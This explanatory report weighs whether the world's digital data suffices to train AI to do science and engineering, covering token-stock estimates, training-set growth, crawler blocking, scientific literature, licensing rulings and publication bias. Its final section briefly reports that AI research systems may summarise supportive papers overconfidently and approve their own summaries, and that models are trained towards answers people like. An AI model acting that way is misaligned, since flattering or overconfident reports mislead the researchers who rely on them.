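# Is there enough digital data to train AI to do science and engineering?

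## The question and the terms needed to answer it

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems such as chatbots and coding assistants learn mostly from web pages, books, scientific papers, computer code, pictures, video and other digital records that people have made. Companies have tended to train each generation of these systems on more data than the last. Researchers have argued for years about whether the data will run short before AI can do scientific and engineering work by itself.

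In October 2022, the podcast host Gus Docker asked Ajeya Cotra whether data would limit AI, given that language and image models were already learning from large parts of the internet (Future of Life Institute, *Ajeya Cotra on Forecasting Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, 2022). Cotra was then a senior research analyst at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. In 2020 she had written a report on when "transformative" AI might arrive, meaning AI able to speed up economic growth about tenfold, and she had since moved her median estimate from 2050 to 2040. She answered that data was one of the few things that could badly upset such an aggressive forecast. She had not thought about it as much as she would have liked, but she doubted that anyone should be confident that it would stall progress.

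Cotra's first reason was that larger training budgets would justify spending more on data. A developer who spends a million dollars on a training run will use whatever text is already available, because paying people to write more would cost too much. Once a run costs a billion dollars, it makes sense to hire scientists and software engineers to advise on what data would teach the model fastest. Cotra also expected smaller models to produce data for larger ones. Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from a score for each attempt, would let a model generate its own data as it runs. And in some subjects, a computer can supply unlimited problems, such as theorems to prove or chess games to play.

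Part of this has proved correct. OpenAI has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models as training demonstrations, according to Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), which forecasts that data shortages will slow a runaway acceleration of AI research but not stop it. Chess and theorem proving are favourable examples, though, because their rules fit on a few pages and a program can easily set new problems and check the answers. No short rule determines whether a new ceramic will last a thousand charging cycles in a battery, so someone has to make it and test it.

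According to IFP, a Washington think tank, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever has since said that the field had reached "peak data", and Elon Musk has warned that AI developers had "exhausted" the supply of human data. Cotra's forecast is now for an earlier date. In an October 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, she said that in the early 2030s AI would probably outperform the best human experts at any task that can be done remotely on a computer.

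### How a model learns from data

A language model is a program with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights, and training adjusts them. In the first and largest stage, pretraining, software cuts text into tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. The model receives a run of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. For example, if a run from a laboratory report ends with "the furnace reached 1,100 degrees and the pellet", the model might give the word "cracked" a probability of one in eight. If the next word is "cracked", the software computes the model's error, or loss, as the logarithm of 1/p, where p is the probability the model gave that word. With logarithms to base 2, a probability of one in eight gives a loss of 3, and one in a thousand gives a loss of about 10. The software then changes the weights slightly to reduce the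 loss on this example and moves on to the next.

To do well on that sentence, a model has to learn something about furnaces and ceramics as well as English. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than a hundred experts, describes pretraining on billions or trillions of examples, with tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months. This produces a "base model", which continues whatever text it receives and does not follow instructions. The guide *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains that developers correct this with a further round of prediction on examples of instructions paired with good replies.

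The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, such as fixing a software bug. A test or a human judge scores the attempt, and the training software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. In mathematics and coding, a computer can often check the attempt, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "verifiable rewards" for this kind of training. It also reports that since January 2025, improvements have come increasingly from what developers do after pretraining and from letting models compute for longer when they answer. This trend fits Cotra's expectation that models would come to generate more of their own data.

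"Data" covers two different supplies. Pretraining uses up records of what people have written or measured. Reinforcement learning uses up tasks, each with a reliable way to score the result, while the model writes the attempts. Cotra did not think reading alone would produce a physicist. In the Future of Life Institute interview, she imagined a system that also proposes experiments and writes papers, with feedback on each. She had earlier argued that training may take longer when it takes a long time to find out whether a task went well.

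### Why bytes mislead

Tokens are also the usual unit for counting data. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) estimates that a token corresponds to about 0.8 of an English word, or four bytes of plain text. Estimates of all the data in the world are usually given in bytes of storage instead, and these totals are enormous but not very informative. By the paper's figures, an average web page holds about 7,000 bytes of plain text, which is some 1,750 tokens or 1,400 words. The whole page takes up ten to twenty times as many bytes because it also contains formatting code and scripts. The stored size of the same content can also differ by orders of magnitude depending on how it is compressed.

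Even a perfect count of the content would not show how much of it a model can learn. Shuffling the pixels of a dog photograph at random keeps the number of pixels the same but leaves almost nothing to learn. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) measures this difference by dividing the information in a dataset into a random part, which a model with a given amount of computation cannot predict, and a structured part, which the model can absorb into its weights. A rough estimate of the structured part is the area between the model's loss curve during training and the curve's final level. This area is close to zero for random data, and it is larger for data with more structure because the loss keeps falling for longer.

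Finzi and colleagues used a more careful version of this method to compare web text, records of chess games and a set of small images, with models of up to 160 million weights, which is tiny by current standards. Text held the most structure, followed by chess and then the images. The images held the most information in total, but over 99% of it was random, such as the exact value of each pixel. Text also had the most structure in an extrapolation to a trillion tokens and roughly the computation used to train Llama 3 70B, a large language model from 2024. Finzi and colleagues measure how much structure a model absorbs, and they stress that this structure may be of no use for a particular task. Still, an archive of telescope images can contain many times more bytes than a library and give a model less to learn.

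### The work that AI would have to do

"Doing science and engineering" needs a definition too. Holden Karnofsky's 2021 *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* proposed one called PASTA, a "process for automating scientific and technological advancement". PASTA is AI that could do essentially all the human activities needed to speed up scientific and technological progress, whether as a single system or as several with different roles. This is a high standard, but an AI could meet it and still be very bad at unrelated activities such as cooking or diplomacy.

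Karnofsky also described two ways to train an AI to advance science. The first, which he called wildly impractical, would in principle treat science as a game, with moves such as downloading a paper or designing an experiment, and a panel of judges to score the AI's progress. He thought it more realistic to train separate systems for separate roles, such as writing papers or criticising blueprints, because people already do these jobs and could generate a lot of data on what doing them well looks like. This second approach depends on how much of a scientist's work is recorded in a form that a model can learn from.

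In June 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI published a finer list of activities for AI research. *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* sorts more than sixty tasks into six categories: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. "Run", for example, includes watching a training run for trouble and keeping a large cluster of computers healthy. The title refers to O*NET, a database of the tasks in about a thousand American jobs. Epoch AI considered sorting the tasks by stage of training but decided against it, partly because real training is far messier than a division into pretraining and what follows. It presents the list as a first attempt and acknowledges that future AI might make progress by routes that look nothing like human research.

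The six categories fit other sciences reasonably well. For example, a university group might be looking for a better solid electrolyte, a material that carries ions through a battery in place of a flammable liquid. The group first decides which family of compounds to try. Most of the reasoning happens in conversation, and perhaps a paragraph of it reaches a grant application. Air Street Press' *AI needs science’s search history*, a newsletter from an investment firm, makes the same point about biology, where people reason in hallways, at the bench and on whiteboards. The group then designs the experiment. This step usually does leave a record, because a student writes down the powders, temperatures and heating times in a laboratory notebook.

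Building software can leave a much fuller record than getting equipment to work. If the student writes a script to process the measurements and keeps it under version control (software that saves every change), the script's whole history survives. The afternoon spent getting the furnace to heat evenly leaves almost no record, and Reinhardt points out in *Teaching AI How Science Actually Works* that such work is a large part of science. When the group runs the experiment, the instrument automatically saves a file for each measurement. A failed run may get a line in the notebook. According to Magas, in *Experimental Attempts in Electronic Lab Notebooks*, researchers often note failures and their attempts to fix them, but public collections of such notes remain scarce.

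Analysis leaves scripts and spreadsheets, but these don't always show why someone excluded three of twenty pellets. Such gaps are common even in prominent papers. *Reconstructing Implicit Scientific Knowledge* (2026) reports an attempt by AI agents to reproduce thirteen astrophysics papers from *Nature*, starting from the data. In eleven of them, at least one issue kept the agents from finding a single, fully specified path to the published result. The sample is small and covers only one field.

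Last, the group communicates its results. According to *Visible, Trackable, Forkable* (2026), outsiders see the published paper but none of the steps that led to it. Research branches and doubles back, but authors write it up as a linear story. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) calls what is lost the "Storytelling Tax".

Research done entirely on a computer can leave a record that hardly any human laboratory project matches. *Scientist World* (2026) describes a collection of research attempts by AI systems, with every step preserved. The average attempt lasted 5.4 hours and produced 3.7 revisions of the research idea, 25 experiments with logs, and 35 saved versions of the code. The AI company Anthropic says AI agents advanced much faster in coding than in biology because software has structured records and outputs that a test can check in moments, while biology has few checks that are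 both simple and meaningful.

### Quantity, quality and coverage

People who disagree about whether AI is running out of data are sometimes talking about different shortages. A Forethought essay distinguishes three kinds, a division it credits to Herbie Bradley. A shortage of quantity means that developers have some data of the right kind, such as encyclopaedia articles, but too little of it. A shortage of quality means that the data show the right skill at too low a standard, and developers need better examples, such as an expert's worked solutions to hard mathematical problems. A shortage of coverage means that the data contain no examples of the skill at all, as when a collection of finished financial spreadsheets includes nothing to show how anyone built them. AI research has a gap of this kind, since code is abundant but there is much less data that demonstrates research taste, the judgement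 of which experiments are worth running.

Biology has too little data. Models can learn from the existing measurements of cells, but these are nothing like "an internet's worth of data", as Ambrose Carr puts it in *4 strategies for scaling biological data for AI-based discovery*. More measurements of the same kind would help.

*Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes the other two problems, shortages of quality and coverage, in the battery group's field. Quality is a problem because researchers calculate how well a material conducts ions from a sample's electrical resistance and dimensions, so a published figure may reflect the sample's shape more than the material. Specialists know which figures to distrust, but a model trained on the papers learns from good and bad figures alike. Coverage is a problem because some findings are missing from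 the literature altogether. Several groups have tested whole families of candidate materials and dropped them without publishing the negative results, and some recipes regularly produce unwanted by-products that the published protocols do not mention.

How much a gap in coverage matters depends on whether skills carry over from one domain to another, which is disputed. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (2025), Cotra asked whether a model trained mostly on games, code and simulations might learn well enough in general to cope where data are hard to collect. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist, expected that much of the learning would have to happen inside real organisations doing real tasks, though he agreed that strong transfer from games to open-ended work would be evidence against his view. If skills do transfer that well, developers can leave many gaps unfilled; otherwise, someone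 will have to record the missing work.

Whether the world's digital record is large enough to teach an AI to do research depends on whether "enough" refers to the quantity of data, its reliability, or its coverage. A tenfold increase in published papers on solid electrolytes would relieve a shortage of quantity. But some of the new papers would also report misleading conductivities, and they would still leave out failed syntheses and abandoned candidates.

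## How much text and video exists, and how fast training uses it

Quantity is the easiest of the three kinds of shortage to measure. Villalobos and colleagues published the best-known estimate in 2022 and revised it heavily in 2024. They forecast that sometime between 2026 and 2032, a single training run will use all the suitable public text that people have written, if training sets keep growing at the usual rate. The calculation is simple enough to redo by hand.

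### Text on the public web

The calculation starts with the indexed web, the pages that a search engine can find. The team estimated the size of Google's index from the number of results Google reports for individual words. Suppose the word "furnace" appears on one page in a thousand in a large sample of web text. If Google reports 250 million results for "furnace", its index should hold about 250 billion pages. The team did this with 100 words and got a median of 250 billion pages, with a 95% range of 100 billion to 1,200 billion.

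The estimate of how much text each page holds comes from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that developers use to build most open training sets. At about 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and four bytes per token, 250 billion pages contain roughly 440 trillion tokens. The published median is higher, at 510 trillion, because it comes from a simulation that draws each quantity from its whole range of plausible values. The 95% range is 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion tokens.

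Most of that uncertainty is about the number of pages. Google's search page, for instance, shows about half as many results as the programming interface the team used. The method also assumes that the sample of web text resembles the index, which may not be true for languages other than English. About 45% of the pages in Common Crawl are in English, but an observatory of online languages estimates that only 20% of the web's content is in English. If the lower figure is right, there could be 2.25 times as much text as the team estimated.

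Common Crawl covers about 75 billion distinct web addresses, which hold about 130 trillion tokens. As an upper limit, the team also estimated how much text people have ever put online, including on pages that search engines can't reach. They used statistics from large platforms to estimate that users uploaded between 180 trillion and 500 trillion tokens of text in 2024. They then assumed that the average user had always written at the same rate and added up the years, which gave about 3,100 trillion tokens for the whole web, six times the indexed part.

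### Closed platforms and private messages

Much of the remaining text sits on platforms that require a login. Facebook's three billion users each write about one post and five comments a month. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that this adds up to 10 trillion tokens a year, or 100 trillion over a decade. Facebook has 3.6% of web traffic, so if these platforms hold text in proportion to their traffic, together they hold about 3,000 trillion tokens. The same calculation based on Reddit gives a total of only 140 trillion. The team averaged the totals from four platforms to get 760 trillion, which they expect to be accurate only to within a factor of ten.

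Private messages may amount to even more. In 2020, Meta's messaging apps handled 100 billion messages a day, and a sample of WhatsApp messages averaged 5.66 words each. The paper converts this to 4.5 tokens per message, but at its own rate of 0.8 words per token the figure should be about seven. The lower figure gives 165 trillion tokens a year and a total of more than 1,000 trillion. Email might add another 625 trillion, if one in ten emails is unique and the unique ones average 50 words. The usefulness of such text for training is not well documented.

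### Pictures, video and the rest of the world's bytes

Comparing images with text requires an estimate of how many text tokens an image is worth. One earlier study found that an image holds at least as much information as three tokens of text, while software that prepares images for a model often turns each one into hundreds of tokens. Villalobos and colleagues chose a value in between, 30 tokens per image. People take roughly a trillion photographs a year, so ten years of photographs come to about 300 trillion tokens.

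For video, the team counted each second as one image, or 30 tokens. Users upload more than 500 hours of video to YouTube every minute, or about a trillion seconds a year. The team estimated ten years of uploads at 100 trillion tokens and scaled this up by YouTube's 7% share of internet traffic, to reach 1,350 trillion for all video. But at 30 tokens a second, ten years of uploads come to 300 trillion tokens, so on these assumptions the total should be about three times higher. The rate of 30 may be too high, though. If the useful part of a video is mostly speech, the rate is at most four or five tokens a second.

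The amount of video could grow quickly. Manufacturers made seven billion image sensors in 2020, and if all of them recorded continuously, in a year they would produce a thousand times as much video as the web now holds. There is no comparable way to increase the amount of text. The team calculated that ten million people typing for eight hours a day could write 70 trillion words in a year, about as much as Common Crawl contains, but paying them would cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Cotra's idea of paying experts to write training data therefore works for particular skills but not for pretraining as a whole.

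Estimates of all the world's data are far larger. In a 2018 report cited by Villalobos and colleagues, the market research firm IDC estimated that 33 billion terabytes of data were created, captured or copied that year, and it forecast 175 billion terabytes for 2025. If the 2018 total were all plain text, it would be about 16 million times the size of the indexed web.

But most of it is nothing like text. An hour of high-definition video takes up about three gigabytes, but at 30 tokens a second it comes to only about 108,000 tokens, which would take up less than half a megabyte as plain text. When a million people stream the same film, the network carries a million copies, but a model can learn no more from them than from one. Computers also constantly log their own operation. If a server logs every second that nothing has gone wrong, a model can soon predict the next line and learns nothing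 from the rest. IDC later estimated that less than 2% of the data created in 2020 was still in storage the next year. Astronomy and genomics do keep enormous archives, but Villalobos and colleagues left them out of the forecast because the data are so repetitive and noisy.

### The effective stock

Many of the 510 trillion tokens on the indexed web are duplicates, advertising or poor writing, and models often improve when developers remove them. Villalobos and colleagues judged from experiments with filtered web text that, after removing duplicates, developers can keep between 10% and 40% of the text without making the model much worse. Keeping a fifth would leave about 100 trillion tokens.

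Training on the same text several times makes up for some of this loss, though the model gains less with each pass. The team allowed for up to a fivefold gain from repetition. With a threefold gain, 100 trillion tokens are equivalent to 300 trillion used once. Villalobos and colleagues published 300 trillion as their estimate of the effective stock, with a 90% range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

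Their 2022 estimate of high-quality text was only about 10 trillion tokens. They had assumed that good training data needed to be about half books, papers and other carefully chosen sources, and they predicted that developers would use up the supply by 2024. Later experiments showed that well-filtered web text could work better than such collections, and that repeating data did little harm. Almost all of the increase from 10 trillion to 300 trillion came from these two findings rather than from new writing, and further research could change the estimate again.

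### How much text a training run needs

Developers with a fixed amount of compute have to choose between a larger model and more data. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind found that the best results came from about 20 tokens of training data for each parameter, or weight, in the model. A developer who follows this "compute-optimal" rule can work out the size of the training set from the amount of compute alone.

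Training takes about six floating-point operations (FLOP) per weight per token, so training a model with N weights on D tokens takes about C = 6ND FLOP. Under the rule of 20 tokens per weight, N = D/20, so C = 6D²/20 and D = √(20C/6).

For a training run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, 20C/6 is about 1.7 × 10²⁹, and its square root is about 4 × 10¹⁴, or 400 trillion tokens. The model would have 20 trillion weights. Villalobos and colleagues expected training to catch up with the supply of text at roughly this scale. The run would use about a thousand times the compute of Llama 4 Behemoth, the largest listed in an Epoch AI table of language models with entries up to August 2025.

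The data needed for training grows with the square root of compute, so a hundredfold increase in compute calls for only ten times as much data. Training compute has grown by a factor of four to five each year since 2010, according to Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 forecast. At that rate, data should slightly more than double each year. Villalobos and colleagues found a close historical rate, 2.4 times a year, in about 80 language models.

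Many developers use more data than the rule recommends, a practice called overtraining. A smaller model trained on more text costs less to run, which matters to a company with millions of users. Meta trained Llama 3 70B on 15 trillion tokens, more than 200 for each of its 70 billion weights, or ten times the recommended ratio. Training at five times the recommended ratio takes √5, or 2.2, times as much data for the same compute. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that if all leading models were trained at five times the ratio, the stock would run out in 2027 instead of 2028. At a hundred times the ratio, it would have run out in 2025.

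### Why more text buys little time

The supply of text grows more slowly than training sets do. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the web's text grows by 0% to 10% a year. Google's index seems to have stayed about the same size for a decade, perhaps because links disappear almost as fast as new pages arrive, or because Google limits how much it stores. At 10% a year, the web's text would grow by a third in three years, while training sets growing 2.4-fold a year would become 14 times as large. If the text grew at 20% a year instead of 10% for a decade, the extra text would cover only about one more year of growth in demand.

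Adding the private data on closed platforms and messaging apps to a high estimate of the indexed web gives about 3,000 trillion tokens, which would delay exhaustion by about a year and a half. Villalobos and colleagues doubted that developers would get to use this private data, because training on private messages would violate users' privacy and probably lead to lawsuits, and because the data belong to several competing companies that would be unlikely to share them.

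The same arithmetic makes the forecast date more reliable than the estimate of the stock. If the true stock were twice as large as estimated, training sets would reach its size less than ten months later than forecast. An error in the growth rate of training sets would change the date more.

### What the forecast means

The median forecast was that training would use the full effective stock in 2028, with an 80% chance of this happening between 2026 and 2032. Most press coverage was more dramatic. PBS's *AI gold rush for chatbot training data could run out* (2024) reported that AI systems could "soon run out of what keeps making them smarter", and Tamay Besiroglu, one of the paper's authors, compared the situation to a gold rush that depletes a natural resource. Text can be reused to train later models, so the comparison is misleading in one respect. Developers would run out only of additional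 text for larger training sets.

Progress could continue for some time after that. Developers could make models larger without adding training data, and Villalobos and colleagues estimated that this would bring gains equivalent to those from up to a hundredfold increase in compute before levelling off. They also expected developers to find other sources of data, or ways to learn more from less data, because a shortage would give them a strong reason to pay for both.

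The forecast covers general text and does not assess whether any of it teaches a model to plan an experiment. Villalobos and colleagues suggested that future work identify scientifically valuable skills and the data needed to teach them, which could reveal gaps that are not visible in a total token count. A few billion well-chosen tokens might teach a skill that the other 300 trillion do not.

### Training sets since 2024

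The training set sizes that developers publish grew quickly until early 2025 and have not grown since. The *Synthetic pretraining tracker*, a researcher's table that quotes developers' own figures, lists Meta's training sets at 15.6 trillion tokens in July 2024 and about 40 trillion in April 2025. If the largest set had then grown by a factor of 2.4 each year, it would have reached almost 130 trillion tokens by August 2026. None of the later models in the table below was trained on close to that many.

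| Model and developer | Date | Training tokens | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 15.6 trillion | *Synthetic pretraining tracker* |
| Llama 4 Scout (Meta) | April 2025 | about 40 trillion | *Synthetic pretraining tracker* |
| Qwen3 (Alibaba) | May 2025 | 36 trillion | *Synthetic pretraining tracker* |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | January 2026 | 30.5 trillion | *Synthetic pretraining tracker* |
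| GLM-5 (Zhipu AI) | February 2026 | 28.5 trillion | *Synthetic pretraining tracker* |

The technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained the larger of two models on 33 trillion tokens. In August 2026, *LLaDA MoE v2* (2026) reported training on 23.5 trillion tokens, and *Motif 3* (2026) reported 12.5 trillion. The weights or technical details of all these models are public. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do not usually publish the size of their training sets, which could be much larger.

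The totals also overstate how much human writing the models were trained on. About half of the Kimi K2.5 total is a mixture of text and images. LLaDA MoE v2 was trained on two separate samples of 10 trillion tokens, both drawn from the same collection of web text. The *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes a Korean model whose developers used other AI models to generate 4.5 trillion tokens because good Korean text is scarce. Some languages are therefore already short of text, regardless of when the web as a whole runs out.

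Current models, though, train on a lot of data relative to their compute. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion for each token, so training it on 33 trillion tokens took about 10²⁵ FLOP. The rule of 20 tokens per parameter suggests fewer than 6 trillion tokens for that much compute. The rule comes from models that use all their parameters for every token, so it may not apply well to DeepSeek-V4-Pro. But if other developers also train on several times as many tokens as the rule suggests as they add compute, they will run out of text well before 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

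Epoch AI updated its forecast in September 2025. It kept its estimate of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion tokens of public text, estimated that training sets were growing 2.7-fold a year, and thought developers could plausibly exhaust the text before 2027. At that rate, training sets would grow from 40 trillion tokens in April 2025 to 300 trillion in the spring of 2027. The published figures for 2026 make that timing look too early, at least for open models. Epoch AI did not expect an overall data shortage before 2030, because images, video and audio might increase the public stock tenfold or more and models could generate more data. It was unsure whether training on images and video would improve the important abilities as much as training on text does.

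### Compute moved to later stages of training

The evidence suggests that training sets stopped growing because chips were scarce and developers found a cheaper way to improve models, more than because text was scarce. In February 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.5, a very large pretrained model that many people found disappointing. That summer it released GPT-5, which used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5, according to Transformer's 2025 article *Where have the really big AI models gone?* If GPT-5 had followed the earlier trend, it would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, estimated that such a run would have occupied around half of OpenAI's chips for three months, when the company also needed them to serve users and test new methods.

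Meanwhile, reinforcement learning was producing similar gains for much less compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* attributes the drop to OpenAI's focus on scaling up the training that follows pretraining. This later training needs very little human text. According to Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, DeepSeek R1, a model trained to reason through problems, used only tens of millions of tokens of human-written problems and solutions. The model then generated trillions of tokens of its own attempts at the problems and learned from them.

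The shift may have been temporary. In 2025, Epoch AI's researchers thought that reinforcement learning could not keep growing so fast for much more than another year, and they expected OpenAI's GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5. Josh You expected no pretraining run to reach 10²⁷ FLOP before 2027. Under the compute-optimal rule, a run of that size needs about 58 trillion tokens, well within the effective stock.

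More pretraining data does not guarantee a better model. Transformer reported that xAI had pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but it was not clearly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Some observers thought xAI had fallen behind in training methods and was compensating with scale.

### What website owners withhold

All these estimates count text that developers can reach, but a growing number of website owners do not want AI companies to use theirs. A site can use a file called robots.txt to list which crawlers (programs that collect web pages automatically) may visit. The Data Provenance Initiative, a volunteer group that audits training data, examined these files and the terms of service for 14,000 web domains. Longpre, Mahari and colleagues reported in *Consent in Crisis* (2024) that from 2023 to 2024, website owners had closed off about 5% of the text in C4, a widely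 used training set made from Common Crawl. They had closed off 28% of the text from its most important and best-maintained sources. Terms of service restricted the use of 45% of C4.

Sites that refuse crawlers have little effect on when training data runs out. When training sets grow 2.4-fold a year, losing 5% of the stock brings exhaustion forward by about three weeks, and losing 45% brings it forward by about eight months. The loss of quality is more serious, because the sites that refuse crawlers, such as newspapers, tend to have careful and up-to-date writing.

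A robots.txt file is only a request, which crawlers can ignore. In July 2025, Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for about a fifth of all websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default on new customers' sites and testing a system that lets site owners charge crawlers for each page. Some large sites sell access directly. Google, for example, reportedly pays Reddit about $60 million a year. Blocking crawlers doesn't remove the copies AI companies already have, so it mostly limits their access to new text, which the richest companies can pay for.

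## What scientists and engineers have written down, and what they left out

Scientific papers record much of what people know about nature, but they amount to less than 1% of the text on the web. Every paper ever published would fit into a single large training run, with room for ten times as much other text. What a model can learn about research from papers depends more on what researchers chose to write down than on how many papers there are.

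### How much technical writing there is

*SciLaD* (Foppiano, Takeshita and colleagues, 2025) describes a collection of 10,999,210 papers in English that anyone can read for free. The collection contains 68.7 billion tokens, or a little over 6,000 per paper. It includes paragraphs and captions but leaves out equations and the contents of tables, which software struggles to extract from PDF files.

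Scaling this up requires a count of all papers, and plausible counts differ by a factor of almost three. OpenAlex (2026), a free index of research, lists 477 million works. Not all of these are papers, because 192 million came from a recent expansion that includes datasets, software and other research objects (OpenAlex, 2025). The other 285 million include books and editorials as well as papers.

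The growth of journals gives a lower count. Haupka (2026), in *Walden*, found 4.1 million journal articles in the index for 2018 and 5.9 million for 2024, a growth rate of about 6% a year. If output had always grown at that rate, the total published through 2024 would be 17 times the 2024 figure, or about 100 million articles. At 4% a year, it would be 26 times, or about 150 million.

| Number of papers | At 6,000 tokens each | At 12,000 tokens each |
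|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 0.6 trillion | 1.2 trillion |
| 150 million | 0.9 trillion | 1.8 trillion |
| 285 million | 1.7 trillion | 3.4 trillion |

The second length is an assumption that allows for equations, tables and longer works, but the allowance may be too small for mathematical subjects. Gupta (2026) kept the equations in a training set made mainly from mathematics, computer science and theoretical physics papers. The set came to 52 billion tokens, three quarters the size of SciLaD, which covers every field.

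Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the indexed web holds 510 trillion tokens. Even the highest figure in the table is 0.7% of that, and less than a tenth of the 40 trillion tokens that Meta used to train Llama 4 Scout.

Other technical writing adds about the same amount again, though the figures are rougher. The United States has issued more than 12 million patents, or about 120 billion tokens if each has 10,000. The largest commercial database of theses holds more than five million, or perhaps 300 billion tokens. Google estimated in 2010 that the world had about 130 million different books. If one in a hundred is a technical textbook of 200,000 tokens, textbooks add 260 billion. Industrial standards add little, since the International Organization for Standardization has published only about 25,000. Public code is the largest item, with about 900 billion tokens in The Stack v2, a collection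 that the BigCode project released in 2024.

Papers and all of these together total 2 trillion to 5 trillion tokens. Much of this is already on the web, so the earlier forecasts include most of it, and it does little to postpone the date when training uses up the stock.

### Paywalls, licences and the courts

Haupka classed 38% of the 35.2 million journal articles from 2018 to 2024 in the OpenAlex index as closed, meaning no free copy was available. In a version of the index from five months earlier, the share was 42%. The articles are largely the same, so the drop probably reflects OpenAlex's new way of detecting free copies more than any change by publishers. OpenAlex also offers bulk downloads of free papers, with more than 60 million PDFs according to its *Q2 2026 Town Hall* (2026). At 6,000 tokens per paper, that is about 360 billion tokens.

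Permission to read a paper does not always include permission to copy it into a training set. Foppiano and colleagues could not identify a licence for 54% of the free papers they collected, and judged only 32% to be reusable. If 32% of free recent journal articles are also reusable, about a fifth of all recent journal articles are both free to read and clearly licensed for reuse.

Developers sometimes train on copyrighted work without a licence, and in 2025 American courts began to rule on whether they need one. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a federal judge ruled in June that Anthropic could lawfully train on books it had bought and scanned, but could not build a permanent library from pirated copies. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the piracy claims, about $3,000 per book for roughly half a million books. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, decided the same week, another judge ruled for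 Meta because the authors who sued had offered too little evidence of harm to their sales, but he warned that training without permission would often be illegal. In February, a third judge had ruled against a start-up that used Thomson Reuters' legal summaries to train a competing search tool. All three were trial courts, and higher courts may disagree.

The Anthropic ruling helps a developer more with textbooks than with journals. Anyone can buy a textbook and scan it. Publishers mostly sell journals as online subscriptions, under contracts that usually forbid bulk copying. The straightforward way to get paywalled papers is therefore to pay for a licence. Prices have so far been low by AI industry standards. Wiley, one of the largest academic publishers, reported about $40 million in AI licensing revenue in its 2025 financial year. A large AI company can easily afford that, but a university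 group building an open model probably can't.

### Why engineering leaves a thinner public record

Scientists build careers by publishing their discoveries, but engineers in companies rarely gain by publishing, and doing so may hurt the company. A battery manufacturer might spend two years finding the coating speed, drying temperature and pressure that produce cells without defects. Publishing those settings would spare competitors that work, so the company treats them as trade secrets.

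Other engineering records stay private for different reasons. A test report may belong to the customer who paid for it. An analysis of why a part broke could become evidence in a lawsuit, and export laws restrict who may see the design of a jet engine. Government agencies publish some failure analyses, such as those of air crashes, but these cover rare disasters rather than the everyday defects that engineers spend most of their time on. Patents help a little, because an applicant has to explain an invention well enough for a skilled person to make it, but the applicant has no reason to include the factory settings that make it cheap to produce.

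Nobody outside these companies can count such records, so engineering has no equivalent of the estimate for papers. The records' value to an outsider is also uncertain. A drying temperature that works on one production line may not work on another, and a drawing of a pump does not show that the first three versions leaked.

Software is the exception, mainly because the product is itself text. A company that shares a database's code has shared the whole product, which anyone can copy at no cost and run within minutes. Sharing often benefits the company too, because thousands of companies build on the same free components and each gains when another fixes a fault. A bridge builder who published every drawing would get little such help. Programmers maintain these shared components in public and under version control, so the record includes bug reports, rejected proposals and the tests that exposed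 each error. AI's rapid progress in programming is therefore a poor guide to its progress in other branches of engineering, where no comparable record is public.

### Failed experiments and findings that do not hold up

Research papers also have large gaps. *Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026) cites a study of social science experiments which found that strong results were 60 percentage points more likely than null results to be written up, and 40 points more likely to be published. Journal editors can be only part of the cause, since many researchers never write up their null results.

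Chauhan measures the resulting distortion as a "null result gap", the share of hypotheses reported as successful in a body of literature minus the share that prove true or replicate. For psychology, Chauhan takes the first share to be 92%. The second is about 36%, the proportion of 100 published studies that a large replication project reproduced. The gap is therefore 56 percentage points. Chauhan estimates the gap at 60 points for drug discovery and 35 points for cancer biology.

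Chauhan acknowledges that these estimates are loose. The drug discovery estimate relies partly on an attempt to reproduce 53 prominent cancer studies, of which only 11 held up. A replication can also fail because the second laboratory did something slightly different. Chauhan picked these fields because their replications are unusually well documented, and expects smaller gaps in mathematics and some kinds of engineering.

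Because of the missing null results and the false positives, a model's training data is both incomplete and partly wrong. Removing retracted papers would eliminate few of the false positives, because the main public database of retractions has somewhat more than 50,000 entries, or about one in 2,000 papers even by the lowest estimate of the literature's size.

Chauhan's example is ego depletion, the theory that self-control draws on a limited supply that runs down with use. Many early papers supported it, but in 2016 a large replication across several laboratories found little evidence for it. A model that counts papers for and against would still rate the theory as well supported, so it has to give one careful replication more weight than many weaker studies. Chauhan argues that AI research systems could make such errors worse, because they retrieve supportive papers, summarise them too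 confidently and then approve their own summaries. The 2.2-fold estimate of this effect, however, is the product of three assumed factors, not a measurement.

There is some evidence that AI systems, like the literature, favour positive claims. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) concludes from researchers' ratings of AI-generated hypotheses that AI does poorly at proposing that an effect is absent. Publication bias is a likely cause but not the only possible one. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, the position paper that discussed battery materials, points out that developers also train models to give answers that people like, which pushes the models towards the consensus.

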